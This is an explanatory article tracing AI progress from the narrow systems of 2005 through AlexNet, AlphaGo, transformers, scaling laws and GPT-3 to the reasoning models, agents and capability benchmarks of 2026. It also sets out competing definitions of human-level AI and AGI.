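# Progress toward human-level AI since the early 2000s, and how close recent systems are to general intelligence

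## What does human-level AI mean, and what could AI do in the early 2000s?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding speech, planning a route or proving a theorem. Its founders in the 1950s wanted machines with the full breadth of human ability. Most of their successors settled for programs that did one thing well, and this was still the norm around 2005. Twenty years later, a single commercial system can write software, translate between languages, solve research-level mathematics problems and operate a computer. Some of the people who build such systems think they have reached or nearly reached the founders' goal, while others think something essential is missing.

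That quarrel is partly about facts and partly about words. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad cognitive ability at about human level, had arrived. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said much the same. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society added that the field has no generally accepted test.

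### Basic terms

Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the computer infers the rules from examples of inputs and their matching outputs (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021). This lets computers take on tasks that people can do but can't put into instructions, like recognising a face.

A neural network is a machine-learning program made of many simple connected units, with an adjustable number called a weight on each connection. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the output comes closer to the right one. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the example of a 1987 network that turned written English words into sounds. Each change to its weights was meant to make the sounds more correct.

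A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps by itself toward a goal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Tolan and colleagues note that benchmarks drive people's perception of what AI can do, so it matters a lot whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

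### What would count as human level?

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges messages with it can't tell it from a person. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and early leader of AI, suggested in 2005 that the field replace this with an "employment test". AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the passage with Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs from an American job-listing service, including computer programmer, financial examiner, marriage counsellor, dishwasher, roofer's helper and housekeeping cleaner. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He answered by asking what else they thought "human-level" meant, since humans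 do all of them.

Nilsson did relax the test in one respect, by asking only whether people can automate a job, not whether any employer has done so, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes. One of his reasons was that many present-day jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, but few people noticed. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates this to about 2002, while *Measuring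 Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. In the book, AGI meant systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were built. The ability to learn is the most important part of this definition, because a system with many skills does not qualify if it cannot learn new ones.

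Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a similar idea into mathematics. Informally, in the wording that the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) quotes, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts. Formally, the agent's score is a sum over all computable environments:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces that environment, so simple environments count the most. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula is a definition rather than a usable test, and it makes no reference to humans. But it penalises narrowness heavily. IBM's chess computer would have received a very low score, according to the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005).

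OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object more fundamentally that economic value is a contentious basis for choosing research goals. They argue that researchers should give up AGI as a goal because the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. They seem right about the illusion, but it is less clear that researchers need to give up the goal, since they could instead say whose definition they are using each time. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on economic value with Google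 DeepMind's on "most cognitive tasks" and treats such company definitions as political instruments.

Surveys of experts need more precise definitions. AI Impacts, a project that has polled AI researchers several times since 2016, asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether people would adopt them.

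Sarma and colleagues, who say language models drafted most of their text, get that last point wrong by describing full automation as requiring economic deployment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, instead reports on occupations becoming fully "automatable", which depends on what machines could do. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two milestones should then nearly coincide, but the survey's median date for full automation is 69 years after its date for HLMI. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used "HLMI", but set a much lower bar by applying it to machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human.

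The table sets the five definitions side by side.

| Definition | Does physical work count? | Does cost count? | Which human is the yardstick? | Must one system do everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (Nilsson) | Yes | No | Someone who does the job acceptably | No |
| AGI (Goertzel, Legg) | Left open | No | People in general, for breadth more than skill | Yes |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Not excluded | Not mentioned | "Humans", not specified further | Left open |
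| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Yes | Yes | The workers who do each task | No |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Yes | Yes | The workers in each occupation | No |

Some of these entries leave out a disagreement. On physical work, Goertzel's circle talked mostly about cognition but also proposed tests that need a body. In the "coffee test", a robot has to walk into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. Foresight Institute observes that Nilsson's housekeeping cleaner would have to do that and more.

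Authors differ even more on which people AI should be compared with. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems against a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues list a definition under which AI must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Legg now uses two standards, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

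As for the last column, MIRI imagined a team that bundles the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI", superhuman at a few things and terrible at most. It would not have general intelligence, because it couldn't necessarily apply what it learned in one domain to another. Nilsson's position is slightly awkward because his fraction counts jobs regardless of how many machines do them, but the same article argues against piling up special-purpose systems and for a single kind of system that people can teach any job. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes that passage. Requiring one system to pass the vocational exam for every job would also set a standard that, as MIRI concedes, probably no single human could meet.

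People who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is human-level AI. For example, a system that writes software as well as an expert but cannot clean a kitchen can do one of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample. If it could also do the other desk jobs on the list, such as proofreader, paralegal and geographer, it would cover eight of the 22, or 36%, by a rough count. Another eight jobs require manual work, and the remaining six, including receptionist and security guard, require at least being on site. (This count treats all job titles equally, although far more people wash dishes than work as geographers.) OpenAI's charter uses economic value rather than job titles, so a system that outperformed people at all desk work might well qualify in a rich country, depending on what "most" means. Goertzel and Legg would want to know whether the system learned law and geography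 or whether its makers had combined separate programs. The system would not meet the definition of HLMI or of full automation of labour because it cannot clean a kitchen, and it would still fall short if a robot could do the cleaning but cost ten times a cleaner's wage.

### What AI could do around 2005

These distinctions made little practical difference when Nilsson proposed his test, because the AI systems of the time fell far short on all of them, although their best results were impressive.

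In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across roughly 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the most successful covered less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race on 8 October 2005, and five vehicles finished the 132-mile course. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford, won in just under seven hours. Part of the improvement came from machine learning. Stanley's lasers measured the ground close to the car, and its software used the smooth patches they found to learn what drivable ground looked like to a camera, which could see further ahead. But the organisers had given every team the route in advance as a file of nearly 3,000 map points, and the desert had no traffic or pedestrians.

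Chess was the field's great success. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, and in 2006 Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary computer, beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. These programs did not bring machine ultra-intelligence close, although earlier generations had expected more to follow from success at chess. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good wrote, in a line that MIRI quotes, that a grandmaster-strength program would bring people "within an ace" of it. The method also carried over poorly to the board game Go, and the best Go programs of 2005 played like middling amateurs. A Go player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a simple rule for judging who is ahead halfway through a game.

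The best research systems for speech recognition got roughly one word in seven wrong when transcribing telephone conversations, several times the error rate of a careful human. They transcribed newsreaders more accurately. Commercial dictation software worked tolerably for a patient user with a good microphone.

Machine translation was shifting quickly from systems based on dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists to statistical systems, which counted which phrases corresponded to which in large collections of human translations. In a 2005 US government evaluation, Google's statistical system ranked first in translating both Arabic and Chinese into English. It scored about 0.51 for Arabic and 0.35 for Chinese on BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how far the output shares word sequences with human translations. A reader could often get the gist of a translated news story,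 but the text needed editing before publication.

Recognising objects in photographs was arguably the weakest of these abilities, given that small children do it without effort. A leading European contest in 2005 covered only bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people. On Caltech-101, a benchmark of about a hundred categories, good programs in 2006 named the right category for around 65% of pictures after seeing 30 examples of each category. Most of the pictures showed one large object in the middle.

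A team built each of these systems for one task, choosing the inputs, the form of the output and usually also the features the program would use, such as edges and corners in a photograph or frequency bands in a recording. The underlying techniques were often general, with the same statistical models used in speech recognition and genetics, but each finished system was limited to its task. Adams and colleagues wrote that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial human reprogramming. They judged that even the best systems of their day lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old. Probably none of the programs of 2005 could have taken over an entire job on Nilsson's list.

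In his 2008 lecture, Nilsson listed 22 techniques that AI had produced, including neural networks, and asked whether some combination of them would be enough for human-level AI or whether the field needed more tools. He left the question open. He said researchers were applying the tools in biology, medicine and business, but few were working toward the original goal. One of his last slides showed a chart by Peter Hart, another veteran of the field, in which the "age" of AI falls over time, from a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970 to a hot-rod driver of about 20 in 2005, and then to a ten-year-old child at a date Hart marked with two question marks.

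## Which advances between 2005 and 2022 changed what AI could do?

Neural networks were an unfashionable technique when Nilsson included them in his 2008 list of 22, but nearly every advance of the next fifteen years came from them. The basic training method, which dates from the 1980s, hardly changed. Researchers built much larger networks, trained them on much more data, and found arrangements of units that suited pictures, games and text.

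For most of this period, AI methods were more general than the systems they produced. The same program could learn chess or Go, for example, but each training run produced a system that played only one of them. Systems that could do many different tasks arrived only around 2020, and they came out of work on language.

### Translation and speech

The statistical translation systems of 2005 already learned from examples, and Google's engineers improved them largely by supplying more text. By 2007 the engineers were counting word sequences in collections of up to two trillion words, and the translations were still improving as the collections grew. But the systems pieced each sentence together from short phrases, so they often failed to capture how distant words were connected.

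Speech recognition moved to neural networks first. Around 2010, researchers in Toronto and at Microsoft, Google and IBM trained networks with several layers to guess which speech sound, and which part of it, a speaker was making in each hundredth of a second. Microsoft's version made about a third fewer errors on telephone conversations than a comparable system of the older kind. In October 2016, a Microsoft system got about 5.9% of words wrong on a standard set of such conversations, the same as the professional transcribers the company hired. The callers were chatting about set topics, and software of the time performed much worse with strong accents and in noisy rooms.

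Neural translation followed in 2014, with networks that read a whole sentence and then wrote the translation word by word. Google began moving its public service to this method in late 2016, after human raters found about 60% fewer errors than before on simple, isolated sentences. In the same year, Google researchers trained a single network on several languages together. It could translate between Japanese and Korean, although its training examples had paired each only with English. This was a small early case of a system doing a task it had not been trained for. Language models have since largely taken over translation, which is now one of their many abilities.

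### ImageNet and AlexNet

Computer vision changed more abruptly. Around 2012, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a long-standing advocate of neural networks, on the grounds that such networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) tell this story in a prologue to the reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They write that most of their colleagues thought a vision system needed careful design by hand.

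The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, let the two sides compete on equal terms. Programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then named the object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. In 2012 the network that Krizhevsky and colleagues entered, now known as AlexNet, had an error of 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, gives 16.4% for the version trained only on the contest's pictures, which is the fairer number to compare with other years.

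AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. Its first layer slid 96 small filters, each 11 pixels square, across the picture, and each filter responded to one simple pattern wherever it occurred. Later layers combined these responses into more complicated patterns, and the last layer turned the result into a probability for each category. Training adjusted the filters along with all the other weights, so nobody had to specify which patterns to detect.

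Networks of this general kind had existed since the 1980s, but according to Krizhevsky and colleagues they had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". Earlier collections such as Caltech-101 held tens of thousands of pictures at most, few enough for a large network to memorise. ImageNet's makers paid people over the internet to label about 15 million. The computation came from graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many simple sums at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of such sums, and AlexNet took five to six days to train on two of these chips. The team also enlarged its data set with shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. Its experiments suggested that faster chips and bigger data sets would be enough to improve the results.

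The winners' error rates in later years support this, although researchers also improved the designs. The organisers' account covers the contests up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later results.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
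| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The comparison with people depends on which person is tested. In the organisers' study, one annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled another 1,500 and got 5.1% of them wrong. A second, who had practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong, and almost half of those mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. The 5.1% became the human benchmark. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94% in February 2015, ten months before the ResNet result that *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits with passing the benchmark first. The paper cautioned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

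The caution was sensible. Over a third of the first annotator's mistakes were confusions between similar animals, and the contest included more than 120 breeds of dog. GoogLeNet seldom made those mistakes, but it missed small or thin things, such as an ant on a stem, which the annotator never got wrong. When the organisers counted a picture as right if either annotator had named it correctly, human error fell to 2.4%, though on a sample of only 204 pictures.

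AlexNet could only sort pictures into 1,000 categories, but its method was far more general, and most entrants in the ImageNet contest switched to it within a year. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the internet. It matched an early ResNet on ImageNet without using any of the contest's labelled training pictures, and users could give it a new list of categories in plain words.

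### From Atari to AlphaZero

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from scores instead of labelled correct answers. It tries actions without knowing how they will turn out, and gradually comes to favour those that lead to higher scores. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind, then a small London company, combined this method with a deep neural network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learned to play seven Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders, from the pixels on the screen.

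The network estimated a quantity written Q(s, a), the total future score a player can expect after taking action a in situation s. For the best possible play, this obeys the equation

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the score the action earns immediately, s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count a little less. E is the average over random outcomes. In words, an action is worth what it earns now plus what the best next action is worth. At first the network's estimates are meaningless, so the two sides differ. Each training step changes the weights to bring the left side closer to the right.

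Earlier attempts to train neural networks to play games had often been unstable, partly because successive moments in a game are so alike. Mnih and colleagues stored up to a million recent moments and trained their network on random samples of them. With the same design and settings for every game, the program did better than previous learning methods on six of the seven games tested and better than a human expert on three.

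But the team trained a new network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed a standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set, but it also learned each game separately.

Go was harder, because a game lasts around 150 moves with far more options at each than in chess, and no program can search through that many continuations. AlphaGo used one network to narrow the choice of moves and another to judge positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe how they built it:

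1. A "policy network" studied 30 million positions from games between strong human players and learned to predict the next move. It was right 57% of the time, where the best earlier program had managed 44%.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and changed its weights in favour of moves that led to wins. It ended up beating the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A "value network" learned to predict the winner from a position. When the team trained it on whole human games it memorised the results, so they used 30 million positions that each came from a different game of self-play.
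4. During a game, AlphaGo looked ahead along the moves that the policy network rated highly. It judged where they led by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its match with Kasparov. In the second game against Lee it played a move that commentators first took for a mistake. Google DeepMind estimated the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

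AlphaGo depended on human games, but in 2017 AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely by playing itself, starting with only the rules. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program it defeated, examined 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AlphaZero as able to master any two-player game in which both sides see everything (*From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis, 2026). The published evidence covered three such games, with a separately trained network for each.

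The same learning procedure could now master different games, but each trained program could play only one. Games were also unusually convenient tasks because they had exact rules and clear results, and a computer could play millions of practice games without risk. Even superhuman programs had weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a strong Go program built on the same methods, using a tactic that another program had found by probing for weaknesses. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their chess program in 2020.

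### The transformer and AlphaFold

The translation networks of 2014 to 2016 read a sentence one word at a time. This was slow because each step had to wait for the one before it, and the influence of early words tended to fade. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published a design called the transformer, which takes in all the words at once.

It relies on an operation called attention. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with the keys of all the words, and the better the match, the more of that other word's value it mixes in. As a formula,

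Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole text, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In "The cat hid because it was frightened", the word "it" can draw heavily on "cat", however far apart the two words are. A transformer repeats this operation in many layers. It suits graphics processors well because they can make all the comparisons together, although the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text.

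After three and a half days of training on eight processors, the transformer scored 28.4 out of 100 on BLEU for English–German translation, a modest gain of more than two points over the best previous systems. Little in the design is specific to translation, or even to language, and researchers soon used it on images and audio recordings. The leading language models of 2026 still use versions of it.

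Attention was also central to AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind used in 2020 to tackle a fifty-year-old problem in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 starts from the sequence of amino acids and looks up related sequences from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, and the network combines many such clues into a three-dimensional structure. It learned to do this from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had already worked out.

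At an international test in 2020, on proteins whose structures were not yet public, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory results. Hassabis reports that DeepMind went on to predict structures for all 200 million proteins known to science and that over three million researchers use the resulting database. He and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The predictions vary in reliability and show little about how a protein moves. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the approach to DNA and to the small molecules used as drugs.

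AlphaFold is arguably the most useful thing AI produced in these years, but it can only predict protein structures, which is a good reason not to equate usefulness with generality. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and expects future general systems to use AlphaFold as a tool.

### Scaling laws

Language models improved as developers made them bigger, and in January 2020 researchers at OpenAI measured how regular the improvement was. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that really came next. The loss is low if the real text seldom surprises the model. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of training text and the amount of computation.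 Written for computation C, in the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, the relation is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the floor that remains with unlimited computation, because nobody could predict text perfectly, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Kaplan and colleagues left the floor out, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that later studies added it to get a better fit. Moving it to the left and taking logarithms gives

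log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C

which is a straight line with slope −α. A developer could therefore train several small models, draw the line through their results and estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying for it.

The returns from added computation diminish steeply. Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 for computation, so ten times the computation lowers the reducible part of the loss by only 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. The result was still encouraging, because the trend held over the range they tested and more computation could be bought.

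In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind changed the advice on how to divide computation between model size and training text. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on less text. Jared Kaplan's group had recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. Hoffmann's group found that model size and text should grow about equally, and showed it with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla was trained with roughly the same computation as Gopher but over four times as much text, and it did better on most tests.

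*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still finds approximate power laws for ordinary language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats these as local fits rather than laws of nature, since the slope differs between experimental settings. The power laws describe how well a model predicts text, but not how much a given improvement in prediction helps with arithmetic or legal reasoning. Much of the disagreement about whether more computation will lead to human-level AI is about how far better prediction improves such abilities.

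### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In 2018 OpenAI and Google each trained a transformer on a large body of text, then trained copies of it further on labelled examples for particular tasks. Each task needed much less labelled data because the model had already learned something about language. But a company that wanted both a translator and a question-answerer still needed two copies of the model and two sets of examples.

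GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), mostly removed the need to train a model further for each task. It had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. To translate an English word into French, a user could type three other English words with their French equivalents, followed by the word to be translated. The most likely continuation of that text is the French translation, so a model that predicts text well will supply it. The same model could answer trivia questions or do small sums if given examples of those tasks, with no change to its weights.

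GPT-3 often did worse than systems trained for a specific task. The GPT-3 paper claims only that the model sometimes approached the best of these systems, and it lists tests on which the examples in the prompt hardly helped. GPT-3 may also have seen some of the test questions before, since it was trained on much of the web. But people found it hard to tell its short news articles from human ones.

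Whether the model learned from the examples is less clear than the paper's title implies. Sewon Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones barely hurt the accuracy of GPT-3 and similar models on a range of classification tasks. The examples seem to have worked largely by indicating which familiar kind of task the user wanted. This matters for the definition of AGI that Goertzel and his colleagues used, which requires a system to learn things it knew nothing about when it was built. It matters less for Nilsson's employment test, since an employer wants the work done and may not care where the skill came from.

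Unlike AlphaZero or AlexNet, GPT-3 did many different tasks with a single set of weights, and what it learned from one sort of text could help with another. It was therefore not the "Kludge AI" that MIRI had imagined, a bundle of narrow programs. Before 2020, getting a computer to do a new language task usually required collecting data and training a model, but afterwards people could often do it by writing a paragraph-long prompt. Results were mediocre at first, but any improvement to the model could now improve results on hundreds of tasks at once. This change probably matters more than any single record in the period for judging how close AI is to human level.

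GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. When asked to explain something to a child, it might produce more requests like that one. OpenAI addressed this in early 2022 in three stages. First, contractors wrote good responses to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's responses from best to worst, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the model to produce responses that the second network scored highly. OpenAI's raters preferred the responses of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

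ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, offered a model trained in this way on a free chat page and had a million users within five days. It added little technically, but it let people with no training in programming discover that one program could draft a letter, correct a spreadsheet formula and explain a poem. It also stated falsehoods fluently, and within a week Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with it because too many were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 surpassed the original model in March 2023, and reasoning models and agents came later.

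### Self-driving cars and household robots

Progress was much slower for machines that had to act in the physical world, even though they could use the same advances in vision. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won the desert race with Stanley. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Elon Musk promised in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

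Tesla did not make the coast-to-coast drive by Musk's date, and it began selling robotaxi rides only in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each. Google's project, which became Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Brin's prediction was therefore about three years too early for some Phoenix suburbs and much further off for nearly everywhere else.

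The service has since become a real business. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state, according to state regulator figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, which is more a cost problem than a sign of poor driving. Waymo still expands district by district, whereas a person who learned to drive in San Diego can drive in Nashville the same day. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in October in places such as Nashville and San Diego.

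One likely reason for the long delay is that mistakes in physical tasks can do more harm. A chatbot that gets one answer in fifty wrong is still useful, but a car has to handle rare events, such as a mattress on the motorway, correctly almost every time. Another likely reason is a lack of training data. Developers of language models found trillions of words already on the web, but there was no comparable record of what people's hands feel and do when they load a dishwasher.

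Both problems have affected household robots. Bill Gates wrote in *Scientific American* in January 2007 that robots could follow the personal computer into every home, but apart from vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, they did not. In 2010 a research robot at Berkeley folded all 50 towels it was given, none of which it had seen before, but it took about 25 minutes to fold each one.

In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X claims to have sold its first year's production of over 10,000 robots in five days (1X, 2026), although customers could reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when *The Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO that month, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything the robot did. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has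 said that NEO will do most chores autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first.

In July 2026 the robot had new touch-sensing hands, but in *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) judged that it still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected the first American homes to receive it at the end of the year, with human operators still steering it some of the time.

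## How fast have measured abilities risen since 2023?

Language models have improved much faster than household robots. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it failed most programming tasks that take a skilled person over four minutes. By November 2026 the best public models could finish tasks that take a person a working week, according to one second-hand account, and a mathematician working with an unreleased model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Researchers have tried to measure this rise in several ways, but they keep running out of tests that are hard enough.

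### Reasoning models and agents

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 largely because it was bigger. Since 2024, much of the gain has come from an extra stage of training that produces reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own version in January 2025.

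DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries the same mathematics problem several times, and a simple program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Attempt i then gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. Training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, nothing distinguishes them and the model learns nothing, so developers need a large supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

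A model can learn to reason without being shown how. During training, DeepSeek's experimental model began to write longer and longer answers and to check and revisit its own steps. Its accuracy on an American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%. Reasoning models also gave developers a new way to use computation to improve answers, since o1's accuracy kept rising as OpenAI let it think for longer.

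Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that the original models could solve at least as many problems as their reasoning versions, given enough tries at each. The training seemed mostly to make good solutions more frequent. Someone who needs one right answer may not care whether the ability is new or just more reliable. But the finding concerns fairly small models from 2025, and it is harder to believe that those models would have produced the research results of 2026 with enough attempts.

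An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the ordinary software around it (called a harness) runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. Agents do better than chatbots at programming because they can run their code, read the error message and try again. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding a software repair that passes the project's tests.

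Scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, have risen sharply since 2023. That year the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, fixed about 2% of the bugs. On a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 33% in August 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fixed about 81% in November 2025.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

It is hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because a test that was difficult for GPT-4 is usually trivial for its successors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining the results of about 40 benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

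score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a says how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, need not have taken the same tests, as long as models in between overlap with both.

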